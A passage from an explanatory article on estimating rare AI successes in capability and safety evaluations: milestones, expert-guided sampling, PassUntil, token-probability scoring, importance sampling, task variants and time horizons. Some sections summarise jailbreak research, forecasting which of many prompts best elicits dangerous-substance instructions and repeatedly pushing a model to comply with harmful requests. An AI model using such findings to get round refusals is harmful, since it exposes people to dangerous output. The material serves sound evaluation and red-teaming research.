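Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. They chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which should favour the method. GPT-4o attempted six and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo four. The agents had to submit their result at every milestone so software could check it. The researchers ran each full task 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times.

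They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The results for four of the tasks, in per cent:

| Task | Full runs, strict grading | Milestone estimate | Full runs, outcome grading | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
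| Freon volume | 58 | 55.6 | 91 | 0.2 |
| Scavenger hunt | 46 | 39.2 | 79 | 0.4 |
| Double then double | 96 | 95.2 | 96 | 0.4 |
| Agent script | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.8 |

The milestone estimates fitted the strict results well. Only agent script, the programming task with seven poor starting points, fell outside its 97.5% interval.

Under outcome grading, which is closer to what matters in practice, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks. On seven, the real success rate lay outside the interval. Chance in the full runs could explain three of those gaps, but not the other four. In the freon task, which asks for quantities of a refrigerant gas under various conditions, the agent gave the right final answer in 91 of 100 runs, but in 33 of those it had not submitted every intermediate result correctly. The milestone method counts such runs as failures, so its estimate was 55.6%, with an upper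 limit of 64.9%.

Agents could get past a milestone without completing it as expected. In a task about running speeds, the expected intermediate result was in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. In another task, one step had 12 possible answers, so an agent that failed the previous milestone could still guess correctly one time in 12. Sometimes a model worked out what a long program would print without running it, or reached a milestone but forgot to submit it.

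Unplanned routes make the milestone estimate too low by the largest factor when success on the planned route is rare. Suppose the planned route works in 0.25% of runs, as in the two-stage example, and the model finds a different solution in another 2%. The true success rate is then about 2.25%, nine times the milestone estimate.

This experiment is a limited test of a method intended for very rare successes. Under outcome grading, the success rate was at least 25% on nine of the ten tasks, and the tenth had only three successes in 100 runs. The tasks were also short, and larger projects usually allow more solutions, so milestones would probably miss more of them.

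### Paying for expert help in bits

If a model never gets past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use expert best-of-N. At each step, the model generates N possible continuations. The evaluator removes duplicates and sorts the rest from most to least probable according to the model. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one she expects to make progress, and the agent continues from there. The expert only chooses among the model's own suggestions, so this method, unlike a hint, adds no new text to the prompt.

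The further down the list she has to go, the more help she has given. The method measures this help in bits, where each bit halves the estimated probability of success. Choosing the continuation at position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits:

| Position of the expert's choice | Cost in bits | Probability assigned to the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 1/110 |

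The probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list, so they form a valid prior for the position of the first useful continuation. But many other priors would also be valid, and the estimate depends heavily on which one is used.

The main flaw is in the first row of the table, where the expert picks position 1 and the method halves the estimate even though every continuation is right. A model that never fails a task of ten trivial steps would get an estimated success rate of 1/1,024.

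This seems to have happened in the task "double then double", in which the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on through eight milestones. The model succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the estimate was 0.4%, almost exactly the 1/2⁸ that results from choosing the first continuation eight times.

No formula can reliably convert bits of expert help into a chance of success. Suppose an easy task takes 3 bits and a hard one takes 10. Adding seven trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", would bring it to 10 bits as well but hardly change the model's chance of finishing it. The same number of bits would then correspond to two very different success rates.

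Højmark and colleagues trace the flaw to a wrong weight. In statistics, importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by making it happen more often and then weighting each result by p/q, where p is its true probability and q is its probability under the altered sampling. An expert's choice of continuation alters the sampling in this way. If nearly every continuation makes progress, her choice changes little and the weight should be close to 1, but the expert-help method never gives a step a weight above 1/2.

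In their test, an expert guided three runs of each task, choosing from 16 continuations at every step. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the real success rates. The researchers left out guided runs that failed. Counting those runs as zeros would have lowered the estimates further.

### Counting the useful continuations

The same researchers proposed a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio. The model again generates several continuations, but the evaluator keeps the duplicates, and the expert counts how many would make progress and then continues from the best one. If 3 of 10 continuations would make progress at the first step, 8 of 10 at the second and all 10 at the third, the estimated success rate is 0.3 × 0.8 × 1 = 24%. Trivial steps no longer reduce the estimate, and nobody has to define milestones in advance.

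The method assumes that the continuations the expert rejects would never have led to success. It therefore underestimates models that can recover from mistakes, and this error grows as models get better at recovering. It also assumes that all useful continuations are equally good starting points for the next step. Because the expert always continues from the best one, later steps may look easier than they are for the model alone.

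In a test with ten continuations per step, the new method was much more accurate than expert best-of-N. Across the ten tasks, its estimates differed from the outcome-graded success rates by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 55 for expert best-of-N and 14 for milestones. The new method was still far off on some tasks. For freon volume, it estimated 24% when the real rate was 91%. Each estimate came from only three guided runs.

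Small samples also bring back the problem of zeros. If one continuation in 100 is useful, a sample of ten will contain none about 90% of the time. The evaluator could generate thousands more, but an expert would have to read them all.

### A million steps with known answers

Step success rates are much easier to measure when the evaluator knows every correct intermediate state. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

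The researchers used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. Because the strategy determines every correct position, the researchers knew where each move should start. They could therefore test the model on 10,000 moves sampled at random from the whole puzzle, without the model having to reach those positions first.

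The error rate for short responses was on the order of one in a thousand, and error rates stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. If every step is 99.9% accurate, the formula p^L gives a chance of about one in 10⁴⁵⁶ of completing the puzzle, which is too small to measure with any number of full runs.

The estimate also showed how to make the system succeed. The researchers had the model answer each step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors agree on one wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

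1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the chance of completing all the moves is about 99.9%. The researchers ran the full puzzle once with GPT-4.1 mini and this voting rule, and the system finished without an error. One run is little evidence about a success rate, but it shows that measurements of single steps can correctly predict the outcome of a task far too long to test directly.

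Even here, an average per-step rate could have hidden a serious obstacle. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, while almost all the others needed three. A random sample of 10,000 moves has less than a 1% chance of including any particular one. If the model had been unable to make that move, the sample would probably have looked the same, but the system would never have finished.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that step rates may be harder to estimate for other problems. Their prompt also supplied the strategy, so the experiment measured only how reliably the model carried it out. In a hacking task, finding a strategy is often the hard part, and nobody can list all the correct intermediate states.

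### When can evaluators trust the product?

Multiplying milestone rates works best when a task allows only one route. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet, one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, comes close because an agent has to install the software before it can create a wallet, and create the wallet before it can generate an address. Fixing several bugs in a program is a poor fit because the agent can start with any of them. Building a website is a worse fit because there are many ways to write it, and a reference solution for the first half may not suit the agent's plan for the second.

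Evaluators can check the method on tasks that the model sometimes completes. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends predicting the success rate from separate stages and comparing it with the actual rate in full runs. If a model makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the predicted rate is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the prediction is about four times the actual rate. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, or the long history may have distracted the model. If full runs succeed more often than predicted, the model may be recovering from errors or finding other routes.

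The comparison is fair only if the separate stages together get no more time or retries than a full run. The starting points also should not give away information, since telling an agent the goal of the next stage may do part of its planning. Peng and colleagues advise evaluators to fix all these choices before the test and to try several reasonable ways of dividing the task. If one division gives a prediction that is too high and another gives one too low, the test supports no firm conclusion.

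When the prediction and the full-run success rate are both close to zero, comparing them is very unlikely to reveal a problem with the method, yet this is when evaluators most need the check. They would have to test the method on easier tasks of the same kind and assume that the result carries over.

If a model never completes one of the stages, the product of the stage success rates is zero, and the floor effect now occurs at that stage. The evaluator can still set an upper limit on the model's success rate. Suppose a model completes each of the first two stages half the time but fails the third in all of 100 attempts. By the rule of three, its success rate on the third stage is probably below 3%, so its rate on the whole task is probably below about 0.75%. From 100 failed runs of the whole task, the evaluator could conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%.

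That tighter limit is valid only if the model cannot bypass the milestones. Missing a route around them is especially dangerous in a safety test because it makes the model look less capable than it is. A high estimate that starts from the model's own work is a good reason for concern. A low estimate is reassuring only if the evaluators have searched for other routes and found none.

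## Can very rare successes be detected by heavy sampling or token probabilities?

An evaluator can detect a success rate of one in 10,000 by running the model tens of thousands of times. If she can see the probability the model assigns to each token, she may instead be able to calculate how likely a known correct answer is without having to sample it. Both approaches have worked on short answers from small models, but they become expensive or unreliable on long tasks.

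### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make exactly k runs and see whether any succeeds. For a single task this can only give 0% or 100%, so the result is very noisy. Measuring the success rate r in a small sample and calculating 1 − (1 − r)^k is less noisy, but on average gives too low an answer. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, describes the standard solution, which comes from a 2021 paper on OpenAI's Codex model. The evaluator makes n runs, where n is at least k, counts the c successes and calculates

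pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures.

Suppose a model succeeds in two of 20 runs and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 runs, and 8,568 of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 44.7%. The cruder formula, 1 − (1 − 2/20)^5, gives 41.0%.

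If all 20 runs fail, the better formula still estimates pass@k as zero for every k up to 20. Yet 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14% per run, and at that rate the true pass@20 would be 95%.

More randomness in the model's choice of words can lower pass@1 but raise pass@100, because the attempts differ more from one another. An evaluator looking for rare successes may therefore want more randomness than an ordinary user would, and should report the randomness setting.

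### When every run has to succeed

Someone who plans to rely on a model cares more about whether it succeeds every time than whether it can succeed once. The metric pass^k measures this as the probability that k runs all succeed. Given c successes in n runs, an unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), which is zero when c < k. With 20 runs and k = 20, a model that succeeds 19 times therefore gets the same estimate of zero as one that never succeeds.

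Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran into this problem with Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Each model attempted every task 20 times. To keep some resolution, the researchers used (c/n)^k instead, which gives 36% for 19 successes out of 20. This estimate is too high on average, but it stays above zero after a single success. A selection of the results:

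| Model | Success rate | At least one success in 20 | All 20 succeed (estimate) | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14.4% | 46.0% | 0.7% | 274 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 359 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.7% | 25.4% | 0.0% | 378 |

Grok 4.3 failed at least once in 20 attempts at every task, so the unbiased estimate would have been exactly zero. The two weakest models score zero to one decimal place on either formula, although each solved more than a quarter of the tasks at least once. A model with an 80% success rate on a task has only a 1.2% chance of 20 successes in a row, so a strict reliability test can give even quite capable models scores at or near zero.

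### Sampling until something passes

A fixed number of runs wastes effort on easy questions and is too small for hard ones. PassUntil, a method from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, lets the number vary:

1. Generate an answer and grade it immediately.
2. Repeat until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2.
3. Divide r by K, the total number of answers generated, to estimate the success rate.
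4. Give up if K reaches a cap, typically 100,000.

If the first correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 1/40,000, or 0.0025%. If none of 100,000 attempts is correct, the estimate is zero, and by the rule of three the true rate is probably below 3/100,000, or 0.003%.

Estimates from a single success are rough, falling between a third of the true rate and about 20 times that rate nine times out of ten. Lucky early successes also raise the average estimate, which is about nine times too high when the true rate is one in 10,000. This bias disappears if sampling continues until a fixed number of successes r, at least two, and the rate is estimated as (r − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of samples drawn. The correction only works if the cap doesn't cut sampling off first, and the estimate is still noisy.

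Hu and colleagues used the method to test whether results from small models could predict those of a larger one. They trained two series of models, each with seven sizes from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On some tasks, the smallest models succeeded in around one in 100,000 attempts, which an ordinary test would record as zero. Success rates on these tasks rose steadily with model size.

To extrapolate, the researchers started from the well-established finding that a model's loss on the next token falls as a power of its size. The probability of a token is e^(−loss), and multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer adds up their losses. If every token improves at the same pace and its loss can eventually reach zero, the success rate is

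P = exp(−cN^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters, c reflects the difficulty of the task and α sets how quickly the model improves with size. For example, suppose α is 0.5 and a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. A model ten times as large would succeed 2.6% of the time, and one 100 times as large 32% of the time. The formula turns a rate that looks like zero into a forecast.

The researchers fitted the curve to the six smaller models in each series and predicted the success rate of the largest. They did this once for each test as a whole and once by fitting every question separately and averaging the predictions:

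| Test | Actual success rate | Error, one curve for the whole test | Error, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Questions about dates | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19% |

The paper's headline result is the programming prediction, whose error was only 0.05% of the actual rate, but the other errors suggest that this precision was partly luck. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest. Still, all eight predictions were within about a fifth of the actual rate, far closer than anyone could have predicted from scores of zero.

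Fitting a separate curve to each question usually helped because questions improve at different speeds. On one programming problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the sixth. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three succeeded in 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of attempts. Problems like the second had too few successes to fit a curve, so the researchers also used the loss on a known correct answer.

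### Where PassUntil breaks down

Some abilities did not follow the law. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting a date in an odd format. On five of them, improvement sped up as models grew, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, at least one of the two smallest models scored zero even after 100,000 attempts per question.

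The researchers prove that a common explanation for sudden improvement, that a task needs several steps, cannot account for the acceleration they saw. If each step follows the law at its own pace, the easy steps improve first and the slowest one then limits performance, so overall improvement is slower than the law predicts. They suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for solving the task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the results better than the original law, but it had more adjustable numbers, and the researchers did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

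PassUntil also fails when guessing can succeed. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing passes a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement. Open questions can have this problem too. In the film test, the grader accepted any answer that contained the title, so small models could pass by accident when the film was called *It*. The researchers removed nine of the 50 questions for this reason, after finding that large and small models passed them about equally often.

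The biggest obstacle to heavy sampling in current evaluations is the money and time it takes. A hundred thousand short answers from a small model are cheap, but an agent task can take hours. GPT-5.5 costs an average of about $4.50 per run on the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*. At that rate, 100,000 runs of a single task would cost around $450,000, and they would take about 290,000 hours of running time.

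### Scoring a known answer

An evaluator can apply the reference-solution method to a short known answer without waiting for the model to produce it. This usually means adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens, which is called log-likelihood scoring. It takes one pass through the model, involves no randomness and has no floor. If a model gives each token of a 30-token answer a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a billion. The answer would not appear in a test of ordinary size, but the evaluator can calculate its probability immediately and track any rise in later models.

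As with a longer reference solution, the result is only a lower limit on the success rate. Hu and colleagues point out that even a single answer can be split into tokens in different ways. For example, "123" may be one token, two or three. A model can also improve greatly at a task while becoming less likely to use the evaluator's wording. A loss of 1.0 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, so evaluators can learn how loss relates to success only by also sampling answers and grading them.

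Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning. A model might give the correct number a probability of one in a million if it has to answer at once, and 99% after two pages of sound working. The evaluator would have to sample many pieces of reasoning and average the probability of the answer after each. This helps when the model usually reasons well but seldom writes the right answer, but she still needs heavy sampling if good reasoning is rare. She cannot do the calculation if the company hides the reasoning or the token probabilities.

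### Why the wrong options matter

Each multiple-choice question has a single known correct answer, which makes that answer's probability easy to measure, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 40% is right if the other three get 20% each, but wrong if one of them gets 50%.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how closely different scores for each question tracked the computing power used in training. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. The proportion of questions above that threshold fell to about 40% when the researchers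 divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, and fell further when they converted the result into right or wrong.

Earlier work used the Brier score to smooth out apparent jumps, but it did not restore the lost predictability because it also depends on the wrong options. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can change a question's score or leave it unchanged, depending on which options were competing with the correct one, so the effects do not cancel out.

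As models improve, the probabilities they assign to the correct and incorrect options tend to rise together, presumably because models learn what a plausible answer looks like. This gives some hope of predicting both, but for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator can use the raw log-probability of the correct answer as a sign that a model is learning something, but not to predict when the model will start to choose that answer.

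### Why the hardest tasks control pass@k

On a single task, the chance that every run fails shrinks very quickly as the number of runs grows. Average scores over a whole benchmark improve much more slowly because success rates vary across tasks, and tasks with rates near zero stay unsolved long after the model has solved the rest.

Suppose one benchmark has four tasks with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and another has four tasks that each have a success rate of 2.8%. Their average success rates for a single run are about the same.

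| Runs per task | Average pass@k, mixed tasks | Average pass@k, equal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 100% |

On the mixed benchmark, each tenfold increase in runs solves roughly one more task. In a real example from Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 has a higher success rate than Kimi K3 but a lower pass@20, because it has more than three times as many tasks it never solved.

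Earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average pass@k often falls as a power law, ak^(−b). In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the number of tasks with a success rate near p varies as p^(b − 1) for small p. A small b means that many tasks have success rates close to zero. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many runs only halve the share of tasks that remain unsolved.

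Data from 128 maths problems and 159 harmful requests fitted this account. When researchers repeatedly tried to make one model, Llama 3 8B, comply with the harmful requests, their average success rate improved faster than a power law. The model complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average improvement.

The same reasoning gives a way to predict pass@k for large k. After n runs per task, the evaluator cannot measure any success rate below about 1/n, but she knows how many tasks are in that range. She fits a distribution of success rates that puts the right share of tasks there, then uses it to calculate pass@k. In simulations, this method estimated b as accurately as the usual one while using 100 to 10,000 times less compute.

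Fitting the curve requires an assumption about the tasks that scored zero. If some are impossible for the model, pass@k will level off below 100%, but n failures on a task look the same whether its true success rate is one in a million or zero. If every task on the benchmark scores zero, all of them are in the lowest range, and there is nothing from which to estimate the curve's shape.

### Forecasting the most successful prompt

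Success rates also vary between prompts for the same task. A model may almost always refuse or fail on 1,000 prompts, but when millions of people use it, somebody may find a prompt that works. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to try to predict the success rate of the best prompt in a much larger set.

The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The evaluator measures each prompt's success probability p and converts it to a score, −log(−log p). She plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. For many distributions, these points lie close to a straight line, which she extends to rarer prompts.

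Suppose the best prompt in 100 typically succeeds once in a million attempts, and the best in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best in 10,000 will succeed 0.2% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the worse error for a safety test, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, instead of only the highest ones, was too low in 72% of cases.

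Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checked each for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts depend on ten prompts, so an unusual sample can make them inaccurate. They also assume that future prompts will be like the tested ones, whereas a determined attacker will adapt. The method needs some probabilities above zero, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. It forecasts what the same model will do with more prompts and doesn't predict what the next model will be able to do.

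### Making rare successes common

Importance sampling, discussed earlier under expert help, can also estimate very small probabilities. The evaluator alters the sampling so that successes become common, then weights each success by p/q, its probability under the original sampling divided by its probability under the altered sampling. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples.

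For example, suppose the altered sampling makes every successful answer 100,000 times as likely. The evaluator draws 1,000 samples and sees 100 successes, each weighted by 1/100,000. Her estimate of the original rate is 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of runs to get a comparable result.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to do this on three very small language models. Wu and Hilton fed each model random text and estimated how often a particular token would be its top choice for the next token. They used about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities using only 65,536 model calls. Ordinary sampling with that many calls would nearly always have returned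 zero.

Two importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. Two other methods recorded numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to them and used its tail to estimate how often the model would produce the target, without searching for an example. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both approaches outperformed ordinary sampling. But importance sampling needs to find examples of the event, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach for cases where the search fails. Even when a search finds a failure, an evaluator can't tell from that one case how probable failures are, as Parulekar and Liu note.

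Capability evaluations usually measure how often a model succeeds on a fixed prompt, where results vary because of randomness in the model's output. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates such rates by sampling from an altered version of the model in which the event is more frequent. The paper tests this method on more than 300 events, mostly whether a particular token would appear in a short text, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Measuring a rate that low to within 10% would take about 100 billion ordinary runs. For single-token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of preparing the altered model.

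The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the texts were at most 50 tokens long. Length is a serious problem for importance sampling, and an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in one run. An output's weight is the product of a ratio for every token, so if each ratio is 1.1, the weight after 200 tokens is about 190 million. A few outputs with enormous weights can then determine the whole estimate.

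A worse problem is that the altered model may succeed in only one way and miss others that the original model would use. The estimate can then be far too low even though the weights in the sample look stable, and the evaluator couldn't tell without seeing the missing successes.

### Cost and sensitivity compared

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Smallest rate it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
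| Fixed number of runs | n runs per task | Runs are independent | About 1/n |
| PassUntil | About r divided by the success rate, up to the cap | Guessing almost never succeeds | About 1 in 100,000 with the usual cap |
| Probability of a known answer | One pass per answer | The chosen answer is typical of correct ones | No minimum, but gives only a lower limit on success |
| Fitted distribution of success rates | n runs on each of many tasks | The curve continues in the same shape below 1/n | Estimates how many tasks have rates below 1/n, not which ones |
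| Extreme-value forecast | Hundreds of prompts, with a probability for each | The best prompts follow a straight line | Tested on sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the sample |
| Importance sampling | Tens of thousands of model calls, or preparing an altered model | The altered sampling covers all the main ways to succeed | About 1 in a billion in small models |

For a long agent task, an evaluator can usually afford only sampling, with a few dozen runs. Heavy sampling becomes practical when she tests one short step instead. Suppose a model always fails at the same milestone and each attempt at that step costs five cents. A hundred thousand attempts would cost $5,000 and show whether the model completes the step about once in 10,000 tries or far less often.

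## How do easier versions of a task locate a model's limit?

When heavy sampling costs too much or still finds no success, an evaluator can create easier versions of the task, called task variants, reducing the difficulty in stages until the model begins to succeed. Most variants are complete tasks, whereas each of ZeroBench's subquestions covers one part of a question. A convenient measure of a model's limit is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to 50%. Two models that both score zero on the original task may have very different limits.

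### Five variants and two models

Suppose our evaluator builds a much harder practice network. The model has to break in from outside, avoid an alarm system, cross six machines and decrypt a file, which would take an expert 32 hours. She then makes five easier variants, each of which keeps all the changes before it, and asks an expert to time them. Two new models make 20 runs at every version, with these (invented) results:

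| Version | Change | Expert's time | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 32 hours | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Variant 1 | Shorten the task: start with a login inside the network | 16 hours | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Variant 2 | Remove an obstacle: switch off the alarm | 8 hours | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Variant 3 | Supply a tool: a program that exploits the main flaw | 4 hours | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
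| Variant 4 | Relax the success criterion: copy the file without decrypting it | 2 hours | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Variant 5 | Turn a numerical dial: two machines to cross instead of six | 1 hour | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Model F succeeds 70% of the time on four-hour tasks and 30% on eight-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to an estimated 50% at 5.7 hours, which is halfway between four and eight on a scale where each step doubles the time. Model E falls to 50% at 1.4 hours, so Model F can handle tasks about four times as long, although both models scored zero on the original task.

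The series also suggests what holds each model back. Model F improves most when the evaluator supplies the exploit program, and Model E improves most when there are fewer machines to cross.

The easiest way to make a long series of versions is to vary a number, because a program can generate sums with any number of digits, questions that link any number of facts, or puzzles of any size. Mittal's test with hidden chains varied the number of links, and Qwen2.5-72B reached its limit at about 11 links.

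### Fitting a curve to the results

Reading the limit off two neighbouring variants ignores the other results. A logistic curve uses all of them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the probability of success, t is the expert's time, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly its odds of success fall each time t doubles. At 50% the left side is zero, so the limit is t = 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln(4), or about 1.39, so t = 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

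With t in hours, the best fit for Model F has α = 4.2 and β = 1.68. Model F's 50% limit is therefore 5.7 hours, and its 80% limit is 3.2 hours. Given random variation in the runs, the 95% range for the 50% limit is about 4.5 to 7.2 hours.

The curve also gives estimated success rates on the original task of about 1.5% for Model F and 0.05% for Model E. If these estimates are right, using all 120 runs on the original task would have produced about two successes from Model F and probably none from Model E. The variants are more informative because many of their success rates are closer to 50%.

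### From variants to time horizons

A time horizon comes from the same kind of curve, fitted to many different tasks instead of variants of one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the fitted curve. When models complete a task, they are usually several times faster than the professionals.

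The results depend on which tasks are in the set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates before and after an expansion from 170 tasks to 228:

| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks | Interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
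| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

GPT-4 would almost certainly have scored zero on a test of only eight-hour tasks. Including shorter tasks made it possible to measure its ability and how much later models had improved. Expanding the task set lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer models', so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

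METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports the update's main figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

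### A token cap as a difficulty setting

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, applies the method to a set of hacking tasks with a stricter threshold of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that models' 80% horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend.

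AISI limits each run to 2.5 million tokens, although it allows up to 100 million in its larger simulated attacks. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap keeps scores away from the ceiling by making the tasks harder, just as an easier variant raises scores from the floor.

Even so, by May the cap barely limited success on the longest tasks. Under the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six in every run, and GPT-5.5 consistently completed five. GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth in every run once AISI removed the cap.

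An evaluator whose models all score zero can raise the token cap. A time horizon measured under a cap depends on how efficiently the model uses tokens as well as on what it can do. AISI finds that recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed cap probably understates how quickly the best achievable performance is improving.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Two tasks that each take a person an hour may need quite different abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating tasks on 18 scales instead of by human time. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a task is and how much material it contains. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category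 of 5 or above.

An AI model assigns the ratings using written descriptions of each level. The researchers rated 16,108 questions this way to create a test set called ADeLe. A tested model's results give a success curve for each scale, and each curve gives an ability score on the same scale as the demands.

Suppose a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. The evaluator should therefore build a variant that lowers the second demand from 4 to 2. Lowering the third wouldn't help, because the model already exceeds it.

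In tests with 15 models, these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the text alone, especially for new kinds of task. This is good evidence for using the scales on benchmark questions, but weaker evidence for using them on projects that last several days, in which a model must also recover from its own mistakes.

### Do variants differ only in difficulty?

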